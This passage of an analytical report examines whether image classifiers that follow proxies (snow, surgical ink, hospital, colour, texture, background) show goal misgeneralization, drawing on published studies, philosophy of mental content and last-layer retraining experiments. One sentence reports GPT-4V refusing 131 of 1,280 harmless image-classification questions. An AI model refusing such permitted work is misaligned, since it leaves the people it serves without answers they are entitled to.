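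The lesions were the same in each set, so the disease can't explain the 41 extra false alarms. Heat maps of the pixels that most affect the score also highlighted the ink. This is better evidence than the wolf study because the researchers changed the suspected proxy without changing the intended target. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that ink was especially common in the melanoma pictures used for training.

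The classifier clearly meets the first two of the three demands. It behaved badly on marked moles, but it could still tell melanomas from moles when both had ink around them, with an AUC of 0.922. Raising the score threshold for flagging marked lesions would remove many of the false alarms, and that tuning is minimal because it changes only one number.

It doesn't meet the third demand if the attributed goal is to detect ink. A pure ink detector would have flagged all 130 marked lesions, with an AUC of 0.5, whereas this classifier correctly left 49 marked moles unflagged. Those 49 moles also count against a mixed goal, such as "flag anything that looks malignant or has ink on it". The classifier seems to have still responded mostly to the lesion, with the ink pushing up its score.

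### Which hospital took the X-ray?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A classifier trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

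A rule that uses only the hospital can score well at detecting pneumonia in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia cases, or 91.5%, and NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 other images, or 79.9%. If a rule gives every Mount Sinai image one score and every NIH image a lower one, its AUC is the average of those two shares, which is 0.857. The researchers calculated an AUC of 0.861 for such a rule on the test images alone.

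That rule is useless within a single hospital, and the trained classifier also did worse there, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. So its overall AUC of 0.931 must come mainly from comparisons between hospitals. About 73% of all pairs (0.915 × 0.799) match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. To reach 0.931 overall, the classifier must have ranked roughly 98% or more of those pairs correctly.

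The researchers also trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used the small metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other regions were also enough on their own to identify the hospital. This shows that the images contain the proxy, but it doesn't show that the pneumonia classifier used it.

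For that, they ran another experiment. They made five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution and 5% with pneumonia, varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the institutions, and trained a new classifier on each set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two institutions | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
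| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifiers did on the hospitals they were trained on, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. They scored lower there than the balanced classifier, although these scores are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases (the 95% interval for the 0.641 is 0.552 to 0.730). This pattern is strong evidence that the classifiers used the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis.

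It's much weaker evidence that they had "detect hospital" as a goal. A pure hospital detector would have an AUC of 0.5 within any one hospital, and the classifier trained on the full data did far better than that at both. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was also no worse than its results within either of the original institutions. In Indiana it had lost a helpful clue, like the text classifier without its headers, but it doesn't seem to have become worse at reading lungs. A sharper test would have reversed the clue, for example by training on the set in the first row and testing on patients divided as in the last row.

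*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) examines a related clue, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. Technicians often use a different direction for patients who are too ill to stand. A classifier trained to ignore this direction did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. So a network of this kind can learn to do the intended task better, but success after retraining is only indirect evidence of what the original network could do.

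Testing a classifier at an outside hospital won't expose every proxy. Zech and colleagues point out that images of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube doctors inserted to treat it. A classifier that learned to detect tubes might do well at any hospital that follows the same practice, but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

The face classifier is the least convincing of the four cases. Shah, Varma and colleagues describe work, which they say they do not endorse, in which two researchers claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Critics suggested that the people in the "non-criminal" photographs were smiling and the others were frowning. This is a plausible criticism of the photographs, but it doesn't show what the classifier responded to. Also, if faces carry no information about who is a criminal, no amount of tuning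 could make a classifier capable of the intended task, so the failure wouldn't meet the definition of goal misgeneralization.

These studies all appeared between 2016 and 2020, so they can't show how often the medical image models of 2025 and 2026 rely on such cues. A large training set doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore them, since the skin classifier had learned from more than 120,000 images. Some teams that collect skin photographs now try to keep the cues out by asking clinicians not to mark the skin and to centre the lesion with on-screen guides. That should help with ink and rulers, but not with the real differences in disease rates between hospitals, which will remain in any data that developers pool without correcting for them.

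### One function, two descriptions

A sceptic could accept all of these numbers and still object that "poor wolf detector" and "good snow detector" describe the same function from images to labels. The first description treats the wolf classifier's errors as a capability failure at the right task, while the second treats them as goal misgeneralization, meaning success at the wrong task. If the two differ only in how an observer describes the classifier, no experiment on it could tell them apart.

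This is partly right. Both descriptions are true, but "good snow detector" is more informative. Suppose someone is about to show the classifier a husky on snow. "Poor wolf detector" suggests only that a mistake is fairly likely, and it would be just as true of a classifier that guessed. "Good snow detector" predicts the answer "wolf", and it would be false if the classifier output "husky". An experiment can therefore show that the second description is better, but it can't show that snow is the classifier's goal and not just the feature its rule happens to use. This is the same difficulty that one-step tasks raised earlier.

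The objection also applies to the CoinRun agent, which was bad at collecting coins and good at running right. But its skill at dodging obstacles was visible whichever goal an observer attributed to it. The wolf classifier shows only one skill, detecting snow, which is also the goal the observer wants to attribute to it, so the second and third demands rest on the same evidence.

The medical classifiers have the opposite problem. They still rank lesions or lungs reasonably well, which is separate evidence of the retained skill, but that skill keeps them from being near-optimal detectors of ink or hospitals. The closer a classifier comes to following only the proxy, the less evidence there is that it kept any other ability. None of the four cases clearly meets both demands on separate evidence, which may be why Shah, Varma and colleagues list such a general capability for them.

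### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers of mind have argued about a very similar puzzle since the 1980s. A frog snaps at passing flies, and also at small dark pellets thrown past it. The signal in the frog's brain may mean "fly", in which case the frog is wrong about the pellet, or it may mean "small dark moving thing", in which case the frog is right.

On a simple causal theory, a signal means whatever reliably causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's signal, so it means "fly or pellet", and the frog can never make a mistake. This is called the disjunction problem, and it arises for any theory of meaning that lets us redescribe every error as the correct detection of a broader category. The trick reward has the same flaw, because under it every classifier perfectly pursues its own labels.

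The wolf classifier is a close parallel, and the same puzzle arises about which proxy it learned. It responded to light backgrounds as well as to snow, so if it labeled a husky on pale sand "wolf", it could be a snow detector making a mistake or a light-patch detector working correctly.

Fred Dretske first answered by separating a period of learning from later use. While a teacher is correcting the learner, a signal comes to mean whatever it carries information about. Later, the signal can occur without that thing and so be wrong. Jerry Fodor objected that a pellet would also have triggered the signal during the learning period, had one appeared, so the signal was never about flies alone. The wolf classifier illustrates this objection because wolves and snow always went together in its 20 training photographs, and nothing in training favours one over the other as the signal's meaning.

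Dretske later argued that if a system has only one way of detecting something, there may be no definite answer to what it detects. If it can recognize the same thing in several ways, and can learn new ones, the thing itself is all that those ways have in common, and that is what the system's signal means. On this account, it is indeterminate whether the wolf classifier detects wolves or snow. The skin classifier comes closer to having a definite target, because it responds to various features of a lesion as well as to ink. But it could not learn new ways of recognizing lesions once training ended, so it's unclear whether it has a definite target.

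Fodor's own answer was to ask which causal links depend on which. A signal means "wolf" if other things trigger it only because wolves do, and wolves would still trigger it if those other things didn't. With a classifier, someone could carry out this test by editing photographs. Wolves no longer produce the answer "wolf" once the snow is removed, but snow still produces it without a wolf. Wolves therefore trigger the label only because snow does, so the label means "snow", or more likely "light patch", and the classifier is good at detecting something that nobody asked it to detect.

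Ruth Millikan looked instead at what uses the signal, and at what must be true for that use to succeed in the way that explains why the signal exists. Snapping at small dark things has kept frogs alive because some of those things were food. So the signal means something like "food here", and it is mistaken when a pellet triggers it. By the same reasoning, the classifier's label exists to match the animal that people named when they labelled the photographs, so "wolf" means wolf, and giving that label to a husky on snow is an error.

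So Fodor and Millikan would give opposite answers in the wolf case. If the label means "snow", the classifier competently does the wrong thing, which is what a defender of classifier goal misgeneralization needs. If it means "wolf", the classifier has the right goal but pursues it badly, which sounds like a capability failure. Dretske's later view would leave the case unsettled. Fodor's test wouldn't give a clear answer for the skin classifier either, since ink and lesion both raise the score and neither effect seems to depend on the other.

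None of the three was writing about image classifiers, and their theories concern what a signal represents, not what a system is trying to do. A thermometer represents temperature without having any goal about it. Anyone arguing from "the label means snow" to "the goal is to detect snow" needs a definition of goals as broad as the one Shah, Varma and colleagues use.

Karen Neander agreed with Millikan that meaning depends on what a mechanism was selected for, but she disagreed about the frog. She concluded that the frog's signal is about small, dark, moving things, because its visual system helps get the frog fed by responding to those. By the same reasoning, training would have selected the classifier for responding to snow as a means of matching the labels. The classifier would then count as a good snow detector, even though the same training history seemed to support calling it a poor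 wolf detector.

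## Coloured digits and pictures with swapped textures

Researchers had to work out after training whether one classifier was detecting wolves or snow, and whether another was detecting pneumonia or a particular hospital. In two well-known tests, researchers instead built every image from two cues and knew which label each cue indicated. These tests are a good check on the weak form of the sceptical argument, that accuracy can't distinguish lost skill from a wrong target.

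### Red and green digits

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned it into a test called Colored MNIST. The task is to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly gets only 75% right. Then they coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% of the time in another, and only 10% of the time in the test set.

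| Classifier | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Perfect digit reader | 75 | 75 |
| Colour only | 85 | 10 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

The last three rows follow from the design of the test, and the others are measured averages over ten runs.

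A score of 17.1% can't come from guessing. Random guessing between two labels is right about half the time, however hard the images are. On 1,000 images, the standard deviation of that score is 1.6 percentage points, so 17.1% is about 21 standard deviations too low. Giving the same answer every time would also score about 50%, because the two labels are about equally common. Reversing all the network's answers would make them 82.9% accurate, so they contain a lot of information about the label, which the network must have got from the image.

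So accuracy alone can sometimes rule out a complete loss of skill, but it can't show what the network was following. A bug that swapped the two output labels would also push the accuracy of a network that reads digits well far below 50%. Arjovsky and colleagues could attribute the low accuracy to colour because they had added the colours themselves.

The design also makes it possible to estimate how often the network followed colour. In 70% of test images, the digit and the colour point to different labels. The label sides with the digit in 67.5% of all test images and with the colour in 2.5%. In another 7.5%, the digit and colour agree and are both right. If the network always gives the shared answer when they agree, and follows colour in a share c of the conflicts, then

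accuracy = 0.075 + 0.675(1 − c) + 0.025c = 0.75 − 0.65c.

An accuracy of 0.171 gives c = 0.89, so the network followed colour in roughly nine out of ten conflicts.

### Did training reward the wrong cue?

This looks like competent pursuit of a proxy, but it's a weaker case of goal misgeneralization than CoinRun. In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level were never separated during training. Here, the digit and the colour already indicated different labels in 32.5% of the training images, and in about 65% of those the label matched the colour. A network that read the digits perfectly would have scored 75% in training, while one that used only colour would have scored 85%. The network therefore did what its labels rewarded, and one could reasonably say that the fault lay in the feedback and not in how the network generalized.

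Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee for game agents assumes that the reward favours the intended goal in situations where that goal and a proxy differ. Colored MNIST shows why this assumption matters, because training images in which digit shape and colour predicted different labels were common, but most of them had the label that colour predicted.

Invariant risk minimization, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues built the test for, uses the difference between the two training sets. Someone who predicts from colour should be 80% confident in the first set and 90% confident in the second, so no single level of confidence is right for both. Someone who predicts from the digit should be 75% confident in both. The method minimizes

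Σₑ R^e(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w R^e(w × Φ)‖², with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ is the network's output and R^e is its average error in training set e. The second term is a penalty that measures how much the network could reduce its error in that set by making all its outputs more or less confident, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Relying on colour rather than the digit incurs this penalty. The resulting network scored 66.9% on the test, so by the formula above it followed colour in about 12% of conflicts.

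The greyscale network's 73.0% accuracy shows that a network can learn to read the digits nearly as well as the noisy labels allow, but not that the colour-following network had learned to read them. Checking that would require the quick-tuning test, using images with uninformative colours.

Whether colour is a proxy also depends on how the test is set up. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions in which colour is the reliable cue and the digit is not, so a network that follows colour would be using the right cue.

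### What two accuracy scores can identify

Colored MNIST suggests a more general way to distinguish a wrong target from lost skill. The derivation below is original to this report.

Suppose a classifier chooses among k labels. A share r of its answers follows the intended target, a share q follows the proxy, and the rest are uniformly random guesses, each right with probability 1/k. The classifier's accuracy is A on inputs where the target and the proxy give the same label, and C on inputs where they give different labels.

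1. When the cues agree, following either one gives the right answer: A = r + q + (1 − r − q)/k.
2. When they conflict, following the proxy gives a wrong answer: C = r + (1 − r − q)/k.
3. Subtracting the second from the first leaves q = A − C.
4. Putting that back into the second equation gives r = (kC − 1 + q)/(k − 1).

Suppose a two-label classifier scores 0.95 when the cues agree and 0.15 when they conflict. Then q = 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8, and r = (2 × 0.15 − 1 + 0.8)/1 = 0.1. So 80% of its answers follow the proxy, 10% follow the intended target and 10% are guesses.

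On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of input, this classifier scores 0.55. A classifier with r = 0.1 and q = 0 also scores 0.55, although it never follows the proxy and guesses 90% of the time. With two labels, the score on an even mix is always (1 + r)/2, which doesn't depend on q, so an engineer can't tell from the score alone how often the classifier follows the proxy.

The sceptic is therefore right that a single accuracy score on an even mix is not enough to show goal misgeneralization, but two scores are enough if the assumptions hold and someone knows which inputs separate the proxy from the target.

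With more than two labels, the wrong answers also help show whether a model is guessing or following a proxy. When the cues conflict, a model that guesses spreads its wrong answers over all the other labels, while a model that follows the proxy chooses the label the proxy indicates. Accuracy treats these errors the same, but anyone who keeps the individual answers can count them separately.

### When the assumptions fail

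The assumption most likely to fail is that the remaining answers are uniform guesses. Suppose an animal sorter answers "cow" to everything. If cows appear in 90% of the photographs with matching ground and 10% of those with swapped ground, it scores 0.9 and 0.1. The formulas then give q = 0.8 and r = 0, so the sorter appears to rely heavily on the ground even though it ignores the picture. Using equal numbers of cows and camels in each set fixes this, because the sorter then scores 0.5 on both and q is 0.

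The formulas also assume that r and q are the same in both sets. Images with conflicting cues often look strange, so a classifier may stop working on them. If it identifies the animal with accuracy 0.95 on ordinary photographs but guesses on the swapped ones (0.5), the formulas give q = 0.45 and r = 0.45, even though it never follows the ground and the failure is purely one of capability. A conflict score well below chance is much harder to explain this way. With two labels, C = 1/2 + (r − q)/2, so a score below one half means that more answers on the conflicting images followed the proxy than the target.

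Real classifiers may also combine cues instead of following one at a time. Surgical ink raised the skin classifier's score for moles, but the lesion still affected the score. For a classifier like that, q measures how often the proxy changes the answer, not the share of answers that depend on the proxy alone.

The formulas give an impossible result for Colored MNIST. Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test, while digits and guesses are equally accurate in both, so accuracy should fall by 0.75q. The fall from 0.874 to 0.171 gives q = 0.94, and the test score then gives r = 0.18, so q and r add up to more than 1. This is probably because the training score is too high. No rule based on digit and colour could beat 85% on new images from the training conditions, so the network had probably memorized some of the flipped labels. Both scores should come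 from images that weren't used for training.

### Cats with elephant skin

The second test has no label noise and many more possible answers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time, recognize objects by shape or by texture. They made pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

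The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For objects without a distinctive surface, the texture picture showed many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. They then used a method called style transfer to redraw objects with the textures of other pictures. They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis the 80 in which the two categories matched.

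There is no correct label for an elephant-skinned cat, and the researchers told their human participants so. Instead of marking answers right or wrong, they sorted them into those that matched the shape, those that matched the texture and those that matched neither. With S answers matching the shape and T matching the texture,

shape bias = S / (S + T).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks had far lower shape biases, at 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When other participants were told to ignore the shape and pick the texture, they still chose shape much of the time.

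Texture can count as a wrong target only if shape is the intended one. ImageNet's labels don't show which is intended, because a cat in an ordinary photograph has both the shape and the fur of a cat. The argument that shape is intended is based on what people call the pictures with swapped textures and on what developers presumably want.

Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. The object photographs also contained the usual textures, so these correct classifications don't show that the networks could recognize the shapes but relied on texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the same objects, and worse still on line drawings. They may have been poor at recognizing shapes, or they may have had trouble with images so unlike photographs.

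They also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that replaces each picture's texture with the style of a random painting. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, so the preference for texture came from the training data, not the network's design. But this doesn't pass the quick-tuning test, because the network started from ordinary ImageNet weights and then went through the whole stylized dataset 60 times, which is far more than slight tuning.

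### Answers that match neither cue

Unlike accuracy, shape bias distinguishes between wrong answers, but it leaves out those that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias, 80%, as one with 80% and 20%. Shape bias hides that the first model fails to recognize either cue in 90% of the images, which is mostly a capability failure.

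A model that guesses evenly has an expected shape bias of about 50%, the same as one that recognizes both cues perfectly and chooses each equally often. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) includes a model that comes close to guessing because its final classification layer was untrained. That model's shape-bias scores varied widely across categories.

Kim and colleagues also object to the short list of answers. If a network ranks "rabbit" first among 1,000 labels and "cat" second, but "rabbit" isn't on the short list, the test counts the answer as "cat". With the short list, 20% of answers from a large set of ImageNet-trained CNNs matched the shape and 30% matched the texture. With the full list, 4% matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. Three quarters of the answers then matched neither cue, so these networks usually failed to recognize the picture at all.

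The pictures are part of the problem, because people often disagree about which texture they show. In a study with 88 participants, agreement on texture was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shape. Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate, clearer pictures of shapes and textures. They score each model by how high it ranks the correct label among all its possible answers. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new ones.

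However, their new test presents the cues separately, so it measures how well a model recognizes each one alone. It no longer shows which cue the model follows when both are present, as a test for a wrong target must.

### Are the networks biased towards texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the original experiment. The texture pictures also contained colours and pieces of shape, such as the outlines of individual bottles. Texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more texture than shape. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

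Two studies provide some evidence for the second fault. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on stylized images did. In an earlier control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues similarly found that the networks' preference for texture was weaker when the texture was cut to the object's outline.

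Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy each classifier kept. They weakened texture by smoothing the image while preserving its edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid.

| Accuracy kept (%) | Texture weakened | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
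|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, came closest to people. Shuffling small pieces of an image reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing the image did, and Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on local shape.

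But the shuffling may simply have done more damage than the smoothing. By their own measurements, this kind of smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by measuring how much each change blurred the differences between categories, using fixed image features that don't depend on any of the networks. At equal damage, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blurring than under shape distortion, which suggests that they relied more on texture.

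That reversal may not be due to the matching alone, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with a smooth warping of the image. Their measure of damage could also miss information that the networks use. It seems that these older CNNs use both texture and local shape heavily, and that researchers haven't settled which matters more.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish between cue preference (which cue a classifier follows when two cues disagree) and feature reliance (how much it needs a cue to recognize ordinary images). Goal misgeneralization depends on cue preference, but weakening a cue, like taking the headers away from the newsgroup classifier, tests only reliance. So even if Burgert and colleagues are right about reliance, a network could still follow texture when cues conflict.

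### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model combines an image network with a language model, so people can ask it questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested many such models on the original cue-conflict pictures. When the models picked from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

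Gavrikov and colleagues also report cue accuracy, the share of all answers that match either cue. This measure takes into account the answers that match neither cue, which shape bias leaves out. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, refused to answer 131 of the 1,280 questions, which lowered its cue accuracy but didn't affect its shape bias.

Changing only the wording of the question moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its cue accuracy. Since its weights stayed the same, the model must have had access to both cues in some of the pictures, and the question affected which one it used. This is better evidence of an unused ability than retraining can give. But most answers stayed the same whichever cue the researchers asked for.

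These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and training methods continue to change how much a model relies on texture or shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), for instance, reports that guiding a classifier's training with language shifted its answers markedly from texture towards shape.

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked models which of two objects was closer, a question with a correct answer. Closer objects usually look bigger and appear lower in the picture, so the researchers used scenes and photographs in which these cues were misleading. Models of different families and sizes shifted towards the misleading answer. The researchers could still decode the correct order from the models' internal representations of the objects, even when the answer was wrong. Strengthening that signal could correct the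 answers without changing the models' weights.

This is closer to goal misgeneralization than the elephant-skinned cat. The intended target is clear, the models' answers shift towards a known proxy, and there is evidence, independent of those answers, that the models retained useful depth information. A sceptic could still object that a network may contain information it can't use. The successful corrections are evidence against that objection, although the researchers had to intervene inside the model to get them. The answers also only shifted towards the misleading cues, which is a weaker effect than following them almost perfectly.

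### Robustness without correct answers

The sceptic's distrust of accuracy has independent support. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy is a poor measure of robustness because it mixes how well a model does its task with how much a shift affects it. They want a measure that never rises as the shift gets stronger, and that differs between models only when they respond differently to the shift. Accuracy usually meets the first requirement but not the second.

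Their example is a two-label classifier that gives every input the same label. No shift can change its answers, so it's perfectly robust. But its accuracy is 90% when 90% of the inputs have that label and 10% when only 10% do. When the labels are evenly split, its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

The proposed measure, Posterior Agreement, does not need correct labels. It compares a model's outputs on a set of images with its outputs on a shifted version of the same images. It first converts the model's scores for each label into probabilities, using a setting β that controls how sharply they favour the top label. A very low β gives all labels nearly equal probability, so the comparison is not very informative, while a very high β can turn even small changes in the scores into strong disagreement. The measure uses the β that gives the best agreement, and a robust model keeps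 a high agreement even with fairly sharp probabilities.

This separates the constant classifier from the random one, but it probably wouldn't separate a wrong target from lost skill. Suppose a developer photographs each animal once on grass and once on sand. A classifier that tracks the ground reverses its answer every time, and one that guesses changes its answer about half the time. In both cases the best agreement comes from nearly equal probabilities, so both should score close to the bottom. If the shift changed the contrast but left the ground easy to see, the classifier that tracks the ground would score well, because it would consistently follow the wrong cue.

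Carvalho and colleagues also used their measure to decide when to stop training on data with misleading correlations, and they report that this reduced the models' dependence on those correlations. This works only if the shifted images change the misleading feature, so a developer still needs some idea of what that feature might be.

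## Bird classifiers that had learned more than they used

Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, a classifier that follows a proxy shows goal misgeneralization only if it was also capable of the intended task. The researchers who built the wolf, pneumonia and coloured-digit classifiers didn't test for that capability by lightly tuning them. Others have since run a very similar test on bird classifiers.

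### Refitting the last layer

Waterbirds is a set of composite images, each showing a bird from one photograph collection on a background from another. The task is to label the bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, landbirds appear on land and waterbirds on water. In the other 240, or 5%, the background doesn't match the bird. Researchers usually compute accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy.

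Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. All but the last layer of this network turn an image x into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features e(x). The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and in effect answers "waterbird" if the total, w·e(x) + b, is positive. Their method changes only w and b:

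1. Freeze the layers that compute the features, and discard the last layer.
2. Take about 500 images that the network hasn't trained on, with all four combinations equally common, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
3. With yᵢ = 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, choose the w and b that minimize Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·e(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|. The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, which matters when there are four times as many features as images.
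4. Repeat this on ten random balanced subsets, average the weights, and test the classifier on new images.

They did the same for three other tasks. One was to decide whether a person in a photograph is blond, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. The other two used text.

| Task | Proxy | Worst group, before → after (%) | Average, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
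| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| Contradictory sentences (MultiNLI) | Words such as "never" | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The averages weight each group by how common it was in training. They fall a little because the proxy was useful on that mix of inputs.

The bird classifier apparently had the features to tell the birds apart, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Two further results support this. The classifier's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a strong background score could outweigh a correct bird score. And when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, without any tuning, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained on grey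 backgrounds scored 95.5%.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a similar but smaller effect in a different kind of classifier. Hiding the background in 1,000 test images raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1% without changing any weights. Accuracy fell by about nine points in each of the two groups where the background had been helping.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with a method that minimizes the error of the worst group. On Waterbirds, the ordinary classifier scored 68.8% on its worst group, and the classifier trained with the worst-group method scored 90.6%. After their last layers were refitted, they scored 91.1% and 90.0%. The worst-group method had apparently improved how the last layer weighted the features, not the features themselves.

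### Applying the quick-tuning test

Kirichenko and colleagues ran both halves of the quick-tuning test on balanced held-out images. Refitting only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of about 93%, while training every layer from scratch gave 35.6%. The balanced images were therefore far from enough to teach an untrained network the task, and the bird classifier passes the test easily.

Goal misgeneralization also requires the classifier to do well at some other task, such as sorting by background. The standard bird classifier doesn't sort well by background, because it gets about three quarters of even its worst group right. Its answers depend mostly on the bird, though the background sometimes changes them, as ink did for the skin classifier.

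Other versions come closer to showing goal misgeneralization. With a stronger penalty on large weights during the original training, the classifier got only 24.1% of its worst group right. Since there are only two labels, it gave the label that matched the background in the other 75.9%. Refitting its last layer raised the score to 88.0%. In another version, the researchers removed all 240 exceptions from the original training, and refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. Both classifiers followed the background in most of at least one group, and the evidence that they had the intended skill doesn't depend on their wrong answers. None of the wolf, skin, X-ray or face classifiers clearly met both conditions.

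Kirichenko and colleagues also tested coloured digits, using a small network with no pretraining and five labels instead of two. When colour matched the label in 95% of training images, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. When colour matched in 99.5%, refitting raised it from 0% to 80.4%. So a network that follows colour can still have features good enough for reading digits, which the low test score in the original experiment couldn't show.

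### Is the test too easy?

One might object that almost any decent image network would pass this test. The bird classifier started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and that network might have done just as well if it had been refitted without first training on Waterbirds. The refitting images also show which cue is intended, which the original training images did not make clear.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the two controls needed to address the pretraining objection. One was a pretrained network that never trained on the task, and the other was a network trained on the task without pretraining.

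| Network | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, trained on the task, last layer refitted | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Pretrained only, last layer refitted | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Trained on the task only, last layer refitted | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| Pretrained only, all layers tuned on balanced images | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| No earlier training, all layers trained on balanced images | 35.6 | 77.8 |

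For Waterbirds, the objection is largely right. The network that had never trained on the task came within about four points of the one that had. Izmailov and colleagues found almost the same gap, 88.2% against 92.9%. A larger network, pretrained on a dataset whose labels included many of the same kinds of bird, scored 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They concluded that researchers shouldn't use Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a network learns features.

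The Waterbirds network without pretraining got only 6.9% of its worst group right before refitting, so it followed the background much more consistently than the pretrained classifier. After refitting it reached 53.9%, barely better than guessing, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn what distinguishes the birds. Someone looking only at the wrong labels would probably have picked this network as the better example of goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't meet the definition because it was never capable of the intended task.

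For hair colour, by contrast, the network without pretraining reached 85.0% after refitting, so its features for recognizing hair must have come mostly from the original, skewed training data. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that, on every image dataset except Waterbirds, training on the task improved the refitted score of every model they tried. But the margins on CelebA are modest. A network trained from scratch on the balanced images alone reached 77.8%, and a pretrained network with all its layers tuned on them reached 84.4%.

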